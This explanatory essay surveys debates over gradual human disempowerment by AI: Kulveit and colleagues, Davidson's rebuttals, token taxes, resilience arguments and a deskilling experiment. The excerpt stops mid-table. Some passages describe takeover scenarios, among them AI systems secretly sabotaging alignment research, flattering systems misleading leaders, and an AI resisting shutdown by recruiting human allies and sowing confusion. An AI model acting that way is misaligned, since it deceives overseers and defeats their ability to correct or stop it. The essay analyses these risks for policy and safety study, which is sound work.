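Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on the state for their living and the state no longer depends on their taxes, which shifts power from citizens to the government. If the government also decides which AI-made media people may see, to protect them from manipulation, it gains power over their opinions too. Giving voters more direct control might help, but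 it would make the state more vulnerable to whatever was shaping the voters' views.

The same incentives operate in all three areas at once, so there may be no healthy institution left to rescue the others. This part of the argument contains no estimate of how much influence passes along any of these possible routes, and the amount may be very small.

### Why obedient AI systems are not enough

Most technical work on AI safety tries to ensure that a system does what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this work would not prevent disempowerment even if it succeeded, because every system could follow its instructions while society as a whole changed in ways nobody had chosen.

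A retailer's AI system could cut costs as instructed, a television company's could hold viewers' attention, and a minister's could find policies that win votes. Each owner would be satisfied, and no safety test of a single system would find a fault. Yet the retailer's former staff would have no wages, the viewers would spend their evenings alone, and the minister would no longer understand the policies.

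The owners might not be able to change course either. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical corporate board that overrules its AI systems. The share price falls because the systems had the better business strategy. The directors keep the formal right to decide, but they stop using it because the losses are too large.

A serious objection, which 80,000 Hours also lists, is that advanced AI that really served its users might help them foresee the problem and cooperate to prevent it. A good AI adviser would tell a company's board where competition was leading and help it negotiate limits with rivals. Tom Davidson, who worries more about small groups using AI to seize power, also disputes the argument for gradual disempowerment. Good advice would help, but a company that knows a race is harmful may still keep racing if it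 expects its rivals to. The strength of the objection therefore depends heavily on whether AI could make agreements between rivals much easier to reach and enforce. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend research on tools for bargaining and cooperation.

### A prosperous society that nobody steers

Unlike Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe, gradual disempowerment does not require a triggering event. People could lose influence while markets still work, hospitals stay open and output is higher than ever, so a stress test for blackouts or bank runs might not detect it.

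Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich, perhaps through government payments or shares in AI companies, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Most economic activity might eventually consist of building computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, or because the supply chains that feed them are unprofitable to maintain.

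The relative version is harder to judge than the absolute version, which would clearly be an existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours points out that some relative futures could look like a utopia, with happy people in a society managed well by benevolent AI systems, and that humanity might one day choose such an arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues would still count the loss of control as an enormous loss of potential, even if daily life were no worse than now. Someone who cares mainly about welfare may disagree, but people who had given up the means to object would have no protection if the AI systems later became less benevolent.

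### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Besides the economic measures already described, they would track the share of popular media that AI creates and the complexity of legislation, since people have difficulty influencing laws they cannot understand.

They also suggest that governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax AI revenues progressively. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and a country that restrains itself may fall behind one that doesn't. International agreement would therefore matter a great deal.

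Other proposals would strengthen people's position directly, by making democratic processes faster and more representative, or by requiring AI output in law and science to be understandable. One idea is an AI delegate that argues for a person's interests in negotiations too fast or complex for the person to follow. This might preserve some influence, but it would also hand another human role to AI, and the person would need a way to check that the delegate was faithful. A final proposal is research into "ecosystem alignment", meaning how to keep human values and agency intact in a whole society of interacting people, institutions and AI systems. A method for doing this has not yet been developed.

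### Taxing tokens

Irwin and colleagues make a more specific proposal, a token tax. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. The tax would be a surcharge on the customer's bill, paid to the government of the country where the customer is, so countries with no AI companies of their own would also receive some revenue.

The case for it rests on how much governments now depend on taxing work. Irwin and colleagues take a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that a government could raise this way:

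(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε describes how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If ε is 1 and capital receives half of all income, the government can raise at most a third of GDP by taxing work. If capital instead receives 90%, the limit drops to about 9%.

A token tax would be difficult to collect. Companies could report fewer tokens than they used, so the firms that run the data centres would have to check the counts. If that failed, the government could charge a standard amount based on average use of each type of model, an approach borrowed from how Norway taxes oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model. Researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps. A company that ran a freely available model on its own machines would produce no bill, and catching it might require an international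 register of advanced chips.

Irwin and colleagues also consider the objections that the tax would discourage innovation and that the United States would retaliate, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services. They would exempt smaller firms, wait until AI profits became very large, and have groups of countries act together. But waiting is risky, because they also argue that governments must pass the tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. Governments could pass the tax early and set a high profit threshold for paying it.

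The tax would apply only to final consumers, so as not to discourage investment, and would exempt services sold to businesses. It would therefore do little to discourage a company from replacing its accountants with AI services.

Revenue from token taxes could pay for schools, hospitals and a basic income, which would make absolute disempowerment less likely. But a government that relied on this revenue would depend on the use of AI much as an oil state depends on oil. Citizens would need some other power over the government, such as constitutional rights to the money and elections that could still remove the people who spent it.

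## The view that sudden takeover or concentrated power is the greater danger

Some researchers accept that people could lose their influence slowly but think two other dangers are greater. One is a takeover by misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. The other is a small group of people using AI to gain lasting power over everyone else.

Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment involve one of these two dangers, because either the AI systems are misaligned or some people gain the power that others lose. He calls his post very rough and wrote it after a couple of days with the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, several of whom have replied to him.

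### What the tenfold guess covers

Davidson guesses that some forms of gradual disempowerment are "10X less likely" than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The guess covers only scenarios in which every human loses power even though researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment.

Most citizens could lose their influence while a few owners and officials stay in charge. Davidson thinks this is a real risk, but he counts it as concentration of power rather than gradual disempowerment. For most people, it would feel much like the future Kulveit and colleagues describe. The main difference is that the people in charge could still change course.

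The guess also leaves out AI systems that are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Competition might push people to rely on such systems anyway. Davidson considers this version distinct and worth some thought, but he doubts that AI would stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies could set millions of AI systems to research the problem. If those systems were fairly well aligned, they would probably solve it, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary takeover. David Krueger, one of the paper's authors, replies in a comment on the post that even if a solution existed, companies might not use it, because safer systems might perform worse and put them behind their competitors.

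The two sides also mean different things by "solving" alignment. Kulveit says his argument holds even if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between the developer's wishes tolerably well. He accepts that the argument would depend on misalignment if "aligned" meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. Davidson replies that even if AI met only the lower standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

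### Who would own the machines

Davidson agrees that people would stop earning wages, but argues that AI systems would still have owners, who by default would be people. These owners could have AI invest their money for them, much as venture capitalists do now. Even if AI systems earned wages, companies could copy them so cheaply that those wages would fall close to the cost of the computing power they run on. The AI systems would have little left to save, and governments could tax whatever they earned.

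This argument applies only to people who own assets. Davidson expects economic power to become much more concentrated, but he denies that humans would lose it altogether.

Kulveit replies that property rights are less secure than they seem to people in rich, stable countries. Owners keep their shares because a state enforces their claim, and a tax on AI needs a state to collect it. Davidson asks why this would matter more than it does now, since property already depends entirely on the state. Duvenaud's answer, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, is that people who can work can start again if they lose their property.

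 A nurse who loses her savings still has her wages, while someone who lives entirely on investments may have no way to recover.

Duvenaud's historical example is the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, yet they mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. By his account, they ended up slightly poorer while the country grew much richer. That wealth went to other people, so the example fits Davidson's prediction of a shift in power among humans at least as well as it fits a loss of power to machines.

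The same is true of Duvenaud's point about access. At the time of the interview, ordinary investors could not buy shares in Anthropic or xAI, so they could not benefit directly from those companies' growth. A commenter on Davidson's post points out that rules limiting who can invest would hold back AI investors at least as much as human ones. The people allowed to invest would be the ones who gain.

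Duvenaud expects serious trouble to come later, once the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. Suppose a retired couple live on $40,000 a year from their shares. If demand for data centres pushes up the value of their land and their property tax rises to $45,000, they can't afford to stay, even though they still own their shares. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep even a small part of the wealth forever.

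Davidson suggests that governments could use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. That would spread ownership widely and end the need for a new payment from the state each year, though people would still rely on the state to protect what they owned.

### Whether money protects culture

If people keep the money, Davidson expects them to keep their influence over culture too. AI might write most of the songs and stories, but people would choose which ones to pay for. People who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would copy those who were flourishing.

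Kulveit objects that this takes people's tastes as given, when culture largely forms them. Anyone who produces most of a society's culture also shapes what its customers want. He points to anonymous social media accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence right-wing political discussion in the United States.

Davidson answers that people would own the AI systems that produce culture. But owners have to compete, and Duvenaud gives clickbait as an example. Viewers regret the time they spend on it and producers know it is poor, but a producer who switches to long educational programmes loses the audience, and would lose it even if every producer had a loyal AI assistant.

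Another commenter is more hopeful, because AI could make witty writing abundant. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who argued against its interests, partly because so few writers were as witty. With AI, even if groups that favoured human control ran only 1% of the systems producing content, their work might be about as engaging as everyone else's, and readers who liked its message could choose it. This would protect people who already know what they want, but Kulveit worries that AI would change their preferences.

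### Whether leaders would notice

Davidson finds it hardest to believe that the most powerful people would lose control. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If alignment worked, these people could ask truthful AI advisers what was coming and would have strong reasons to listen.

Kulveit thinks this exaggerates how much control leaders have now. The person at the top of a large institution often serves it more than directs it. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King has almost no say in how the government spends the money. An AI system loyal to a government as an institution might leave ministers approving decisions they had not really made. A system loyal to the president personally would avoid this, but it would turn a republic into something close to a dictatorship.

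Davidson asks why the ministers wouldn't see this happening and change the system's goals. British history gives him some support. Kings can keep their titles after losing their power, but Charles I and James II clearly noticed the loss. As another commenter notes, both fought Parliament for control, and Charles was executed and James was deposed.

Davidson himself constructs the best argument against his view on this point. Honest AI might tell customers unwelcome things about their politics and tell companies unwelcome things about their products. Companies might then sell flattering systems and come to believe their own assurances that these were trustworthy. Leaders would have no truthful AI to warn them of an approaching disaster. Davidson found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but he still thinks the scenario is unlikely, because employees would want accurate AI for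 their own use, and honesty on questions that people can check might carry over to those they can't.

### Whether handing over decisions is bad

Davidson also objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat every decision people hand to AI as a loss. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand over control might be a grave mistake if well-aligned AI could do better. He compares human leadership in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

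Duvenaud agrees with much of this. He told 80,000 Hours that in a good future AI would probably make most decisions, as long as people would approve of the results if asked. He fears that competition would determine the values behind those decisions and favour growth for its own sake.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about when people should give up control to AI. A patient who lets an AI system choose her treatment has lost little if it chooses well and she can refuse, but a great deal if nobody can tell when it is wrong. Davidson himself wants strong evidence of deep alignment before people give up control. Krueger fears that people will be persuaded to hand over as much power as possible, as quickly as possible, before anyone has that evidence.

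### Would good advisers end a race?

In response to the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that a truly loyal AI adviser would help its user escape collective action problems, in which each person or country does what makes sense alone and all of them end up worse off. In the forum discussion, Duvenaud called this a good objection and said he was not certain of his own view. He saw the question as whether these problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together.

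Duvenaud imagines several small states in an arms race, each with a highly capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. But they might also compete to make threats they could not withdraw, and the weaker diplomats might reject a complicated deal for fear that it would eventually leave their states powerless. He thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is to cooperate.

Davidson expects the leading powers to cooperate because there are few of them, AI could help them negotiate, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation more rewarding. For example, suppose two countries each gain 3 points a year if both hold back. A country that races alone gains 5 points in the first year, but its rival then races too, and both gain 1 point a year after that. Over ten years, a country gains 30 points if both hold back, but only 14 if it races first.

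The result changes if a one-year lead is permanent. If the country that races first gains 5 points every year, it gains 50 in total by breaking the agreement. Cooperation depends on the other country being able to respond, and a sudden advance in AI might make that impossible. One country would then dominate, which is closer to the concentrated power Davidson fears than to a future in which everyone loses control.

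Krueger adds that rivals may agree to cooperate but still fail to agree on how to divide the gains. A leader might also knowingly accept a bad bargain in which they get a hundred years of wealth and power, and then an AI system takes over. If enough leaders accept, the others may have to do the same to keep up. Davidson thinks this scenario requires misaligned AI, since the leader could otherwise hand over to a system that represented human interests. Krueger says it doesn't require misaligned AI, because people already trade the distant future for what they want now.

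Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, argues that AI advisers would differ in quality. Someone who sues a large company today can sometimes outsmart it, because the company relies on human thinking too. A cheap personal AI assistant would probably lose to the best system the company could afford. The company's AI systems could also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal assistants served people who wanted different things. He still thinks personal assistants would help, but concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

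Kulveit's research group tried to study how AI systems bargain with each other, but cut the work to almost nothing for lack of funding. So his prediction about unequal advisers rests mainly on reasoning.

### If a takeover comes first

The argument from timing is that AI might seize control within a few years, in which case a loss of influence that takes decades may never have time to happen.

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, whose 2019 essay described a slow-rolling catastrophe, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and a president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.

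Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He put the chance within three years near 50% if AI companies failed to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). He also sees a one-in-three chance that, without any slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

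These are one expert's judgements, and even if they are right, they reduce the importance of gradual disempowerment less than they seem to. If gradual disempowerment had a 20% chance of happening in a world without a takeover, a 50% chance that a takeover came first would cut this to 10%, which is still a very large risk.

A better reason to work on sudden dangers first is timing. Davidson argues that people will understand a slow problem better as it develops and will have more capable AI to help with it, whereas a coup or takeover may be impossible to stop once it is visible. Duvenaud partly agrees. He thinks that work on preventing AI from suddenly turning on people is still underfunded, and that research on gradual disempowerment is much less ready to absorb funding.

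Slow losses could also make a takeover easier. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that the most likely course is some gradual disempowerment followed by a coup or another fast loss of power. If someone announced on the radio today that he was the new president, people could call soldiers they know to check, but they would have no one to call once machines had replaced most of the soldiers.

Christiano describes a similar role for confusion in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). He says an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, people on the street might not know whether they were seeing a dangerous AI system or a government abusing its power. A public that had already stopped trusting official information would be easier to confuse.

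### What would change their minds

Experiments on bargaining would provide the most direct evidence on this dispute. Researchers could put people in a simulated arms race and give them AI advisers of equal or unequal ability. If better advisers led to more lasting agreements, Kulveit and Duvenaud would have less reason to worry. Davidson would have more reason to worry if better advisers mainly produced cleverer threats, or deals that only the best-advised side found tolerable.

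Davidson expects executives who dislike what an AI system is doing to change it, and companies could provide evidence on this. He would be wrong if executives regularly tried and failed to change a system that was following its instructions, or gave up because overruling it cost too much.

Profits from AI going to a shrinking group of shareholders would fit Davidson's prediction of concentrated power. But his main economic defence against total disempowerment would be much weaker if governments let AI systems own property and keep their earnings.

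Christiano's forecast will be easier to judge by late 2029. The case for treating takeover as the greater danger would be weaker if AI systems able to overthrow a government had existed for years by then without trying to, and stronger if there were clear evidence that such systems were secretly working against their developers.

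## The view that societies will notice, resist and adapt

Both slow routes to catastrophe depend on people failing to stop changes that harm them. Some researchers doubt this would happen. Workers strike, voters complain and governments pass rules, often late and sometimes badly, and these responses affect how a technology spreads.

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people to fight over AI, perhaps violently, before it can quietly displace them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a calmer view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They think AI's effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, which would give societies time to adapt, though they would have to use that time well.

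### Feedback that corrects

In August 2026 Jedlička criticised both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for considering only reinforcing feedback. He argues that society in their scenarios slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He attributes this to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society merely receives it.

The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's zigzag includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation and protest before explaining why these might fail. But they all say little about how opposition would form or how it would affect the technology. Jedlička describes several social mechanisms that could fill this gap.

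People respond to AI according to how they interpret its effects, whether or not they are right, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they believe it is about to fail. If a company lays off staff after a bad investment and the public blames AI, people will direct their anger at AI. Warnings that people will lose control of AI might also prevent that outcome by persuading enough people to restrict it.

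Beliefs have more effect once people organise around them, which Jedlička calls mobilisation. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He admits such revolts often had little lasting effect, but many of the workers AI now threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. Protesters have already held hunger strikes against AI development and tried to sabotage models by corrupting their training data.

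Jedlička also expects some people to mobilise in defence of AI. Those who work for AI companies, or for employers that depend on such companies, would have good reason to do so. He imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals", each group defining itself against the other.

His next mechanism, path dependence, means that early decisions become hard to reverse once other people have built on them. Britain settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges until the Union's victory in the Civil War helped make one of them standard. A government's first safeguards on AI might last in the same way, but so might a loss of human agency, such as an early decision to run the benefits office with AI.

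Differences between political systems should also prevent a uniform decline. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of influence that is "global and permanent", whereas Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths. The EU has stricter AI laws and a long tradition of protecting workers, China's ruling party tightly controls how companies deploy AI, and the US government has relied mainly on voluntary measures. A country that kept people in important roles could show the others what they had given up. Party control is less reassuring, since a party that can control companies can also suppress complaints.

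Finally, people may become attached to AI or react against it. Jedlička cites a study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and used them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Children who grow up with such companions might later defend them. Other people might feel that a machine that advises and watches them is taking away their freedom, and try to get it back, a response psychologists call reactance.

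### Why conflict is no guarantee of safety

Jedlička predicts sudden turns and serious conflict, not that these mechanisms will keep people safe. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when people's responses to the expected arrival of far more capable AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the AI exists, and it might slow or stop the technology.

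Resistance might also go badly. A government that crushed a revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, or permanently. Jedlička's own example of a technology that changed society through conflict is the printing press. Europe eventually adjusted to it, but few people would want to repeat the process, since printing spread the ideas of the Reformation and plausibly contributed to the wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War.

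He also concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest breaks out. And he accepts that societies may have escaped earlier technological traps by luck, and might not escape one involving AI more capable than people.

Jedlička gives no probabilities, and he says his framework is not a complete predictive model. He makes a good case that a smooth decline is only one possible future, but he doesn't show that people would win the conflicts he expects. If a government put down anti-AI riots with AI surveillance, that would fit both his account and Kulveit's.

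### Slow adoption as a safeguard

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor set out the calmer view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades.

Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained much from it only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similar delay with AI, because a better model has no effect on society until someone builds a product with it and organisations change their habits to use it.

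Suppose a new model reads X-rays better than most doctors. A hospital still has to test it on its own patients, decide who is liable for mistakes and retrain its staff. At each step, someone can refuse or insist on changes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call these steps points of leverage and argue that they would remain even if AI learned to improve itself.

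Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to Kasirzadeh. They agree that the erosion of trust, rising inequality and democratic backsliding deserve more attention than a runaway paperclip machine. But they blame these harms on people and organisations using AI for their own ends, and consider them extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential".

They say little about why such harms would stop short of permanent ruin. Part of their reason seems to be that they expect people to stay in control. They predict that supervising AI and specifying its tasks will take up a growing share of human work, because poorly controlled systems make too many mistakes to be good business.

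This prediction is hard to reconcile with a concession in the same essay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if a person must approve every AI decision, the person will usually end up rubber-stamping them or the company will lose to a less careful competitor. Kulveit and colleagues make almost the same argument. Narayanan and Kapoor propose lighter supervision instead, including regular audits and automatic cut-offs. These measures could keep a system within set limits, but they would not ensure that the people setting the limits had a real choice.

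The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, rejects the normal-technology view more thoroughly in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it safely without aligning it.

Evidence on the speed of adoption has shifted somewhat against this view. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI for highly consequential tasks, and they named the adoption rate as something to watch. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) reports that by December 2026 AI was rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and warns that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. A power company can use AI without letting it run the company. Still, slow institutions offer less protection if the operators of power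 and water systems turn out to be among the faster adopters.

### Which harms regulators can stop

Competition between companies has often made products and workplaces more dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the examples of American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation. An owner who spent money on safety risked losing customers to one who didn't, because customers could rarely tell the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the race to cut safety spending ended in each case once regulators made companies pay for the harm they caused.

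People who hold this view see social media as an exception. People know who made a car that crashes, but there are many possible reasons why teenagers become lonelier or voters angrier, and researchers still disagree about how much to blame the algorithms that choose what people see. Regulators have been slow to act on social media, but they had over a century to develop standards for cars.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A slow loss of judgement, trust or political influence would look much more like the harms of social media, which societies have corrected less well than those of transport. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance, because it suggests that correction will work worst on the losses that worry Kulveit and Kasirzadeh.

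### Is resilience neglected?

Kapoor and colleagues call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks. They want to reform institutions as well as protect them, and would think some of the resistance that Jedlička describes is mistaken. Their examples include opposition to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, and bans on AI legal advice.

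The case for resilience is that people predict social effects poorly, so a society needs defences that work against many kinds of harm. Many observers had warned that AI would manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor say this had not happened by September 2025. Few had foreseen that flattering chatbots would be linked to delusions in some users.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend support for a free press, technical experts in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which should all help regardless of which view of AI is right. They also favour releasing models openly and spreading control over AI more widely, but admit that these measures would make a superintelligent system harder to contain.

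AI resilience now attracts money and attention. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, and that British searches for "AI resilience" rose 4,500% in a year. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) reports that the vast majority of the experts surveyed wanted a highly coordinated effort to build resilience.

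Practice lags behind. In a 2026 Deloitte survey cited by RAND, a US research organisation, only one in five companies already adopting AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* contrasts the detailed plans for building and aligning AI with how little people discuss preparing society to absorb it. It is still fair to call this work neglected, although that is no longer true of its funding.

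### Three recent corrections

The fastest of these corrections followed an accident in October 2023, when a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that Cruise was due to shut down that year. They think losing its licence was a big part of why it fell behind its rival Waymo. The injury was visible, the company responsible was obvious, and regulators had the power to take its cars off the road.

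In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot on the Character.AI service, and his mother sued the company that October. About twenty months after his death, California enacted a law on companion chatbots, Senate Bill 243. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be children, at least every three hours, to take a break.

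A visible tragedy helped bring about this law, but the reminders address a slower harm, a child's growing dependence on a machine. It is encouraging that a shocking case can draw attention to a gradual problem behind it. But a reminder every three hours is a weak remedy that a child can easily ignore.

American video game performers resisted the gradual loss of their work to AI without waiting for a disaster. They feared that studios would use AI to copy their voices and movements instead of hiring them. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, went on strike in July 2024, suspended the strike after almost eleven months, and won a contract in July 2025 that requires consent and disclosure when studios use digital replicas of performers.

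This is the best of the three examples for the view that people will resist gradual disempowerment. But the performers won because the studios still needed them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that source of influence. The performers also had a union to organise them and bargain for them, while people who slowly lose their judgement or their trust in the news have no equivalent.

These cases show that correction is possible, but not how often it happens, because a list like this would leave out losses that nobody noticed.

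### When holding back is costly

Regulation can end a race between companies if one authority has power over all of them, but no authority has that power over countries. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that unsafe AI mostly harms the country that permits it, so governments have good reason to be careful. They compare AI to nuclear power, whose local dangers provoked enough backlash in many countries to hold the industry back.

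This answer is reasonable for accidents but much less convincing for disempowerment, which could come from systems that work well. A country that replaces most of its tax officials with cheaper software gains an immediate advantage over its rivals, while any loss of influence for its citizens comes later and is harder to see. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, where governments may find it hardest to hold back.

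### Attention to visible crises

Governments may also spend their effort on the wrong problems. In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) imagines institutions around 2049, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, arrives. Sahoo argues that their habit of putting dramatic events ahead of slow ones would itself drive people out of government.

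In this account, AI systems that favor attention-grabbing information make short, emotional crises seem more urgent than structural problems. Each crisis takes money and experts away from prevention. An economist who could forecast a slow decline keeps getting moved to the latest emergency, and eventually leaves. Officials then rely more on AI because human deliberation looks slow and expensive, so they get less practice making decisions themselves. The values built into the AI systems gradually go out of date, and few people still have the knowledge or standing to change them.

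In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls below the point of no return in 15 to 20 years if there are no countermeasures. Procedures for contesting AI decisions, combined with a guaranteed minimum of attention to high-impact problems, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. These figures describe the model's behavior and are not a forecast for any real government. The tobacco restrictions discussed earlier show that governments can sometimes deal with a slow harm, even when a rich industry opposes them.

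The recent cases partly support Sahoo. California acted after an injury and a death, while the video game performers dealt with a slow loss through their union rather than government.

Sahoo would give prevention agencies constitutionally protected budgets that only a supermajority could change, so that slow problems are not neglected. He would also require people to deliberate over some major decisions rather than simply ratify an AI recommendation, so that they keep the ability to deliberate. He accepts that this would be wasteful. These protections would have to be adopted early, because his argument implies that institutions become less willing to pay for them as they come to rely on AI.

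### Losing the means of repair

Even a government that wants to act needs accurate information and people who can judge it. Gabe and Shimi (2026) argue in *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* that society can no longer reliably absorb technological shocks. New technologies have harmful uses as well as good ones, and the harmful ones are usually easier to find. Society is exposed to them until its laws and customs adapt.

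AI could make this worse by weakening a society's ability to catch up. Suppose a city uses AI to decide who receives housing support, and the decisions slowly become unfair. To correct them, an official must notice the pattern, which requires reliable records and some idea of what a fair decision would have been. If the staff who once made these decisions have left, and their replacements have only ever approved the system's recommendations, the city may receive many complaints without being able to tell which are justified.

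This is the most serious challenge to the view that societies will adapt, because if it is right, past success at correcting mistakes is a poor guide to future success. It depends on whether AI weakens people's judgement and the information they share. If both remain reliable, Jedlička's protesters and Narayanan's regulators have a reasonable chance of noticing slow losses in time.

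## Does using AI weaken people's skills and judgement?

People have always handed mental work to tools such as shopping lists, usually with little harm. Psychologists call this cognitive offloading. The worry is that it can lead to deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. To detect deskilling, researchers have to take the tool away and see how well people manage alone.

They have done this with adults practising fractions, people solving logic puzzles and doctors searching for growths in the bowel. Judgement is harder to test. Whether someone should leave her husband, for example, depends largely on what she wants, so researchers can't check her decision against a known right answer as they can with fractions.

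### Ten minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5, an OpenAI model, in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given the model each problem and its solution, so a participant who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the same last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on the answers. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

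People who had practised with AI solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped more of these problems (20% compared with 11%).

Much of that gap may come from whom the researchers excluded. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to limit the study to people who could do basic fractions. But people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so the control group probably lost its weakest members. If everyone the researchers dropped had scored zero on the last three problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%. That assumption is too harsh, but it shows that the exclusions could explain much of the gap.

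Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and ran a better experiment with 667 people. Everyone first did three easy problems without help. The researchers excluded people based only on those problems and an attention check, which removed about 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked examples and disappeared before the test. People who had practised with AI then solved 71% of the test problems, against 77% in the control group. Each person had three test problems, so that is roughly one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The AI group skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference could easily be chance.

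The third experiment found a similar loss outside arithmetic, using reading comprehension questions with 168 people in the final sample. After losing access to the assistant, the AI group answered 76% of the questions correctly and skipped 8%, while the control group answered 89% correctly and skipped 1%.

Up to half of the shortfall in correct answers may come from people not trying, rather than from a loss of skill. Skipped fraction problems counted as unsolved, and in both fraction experiments the extra skipping was about half as large as the shortfall. This explanation is plausible because people are unlikely to forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so working alone feels like more effort. They also think that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can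 do.

### People who asked for the answer

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. Their test results differed a good deal.

| Use of the assistant | People | Problems solved alone | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
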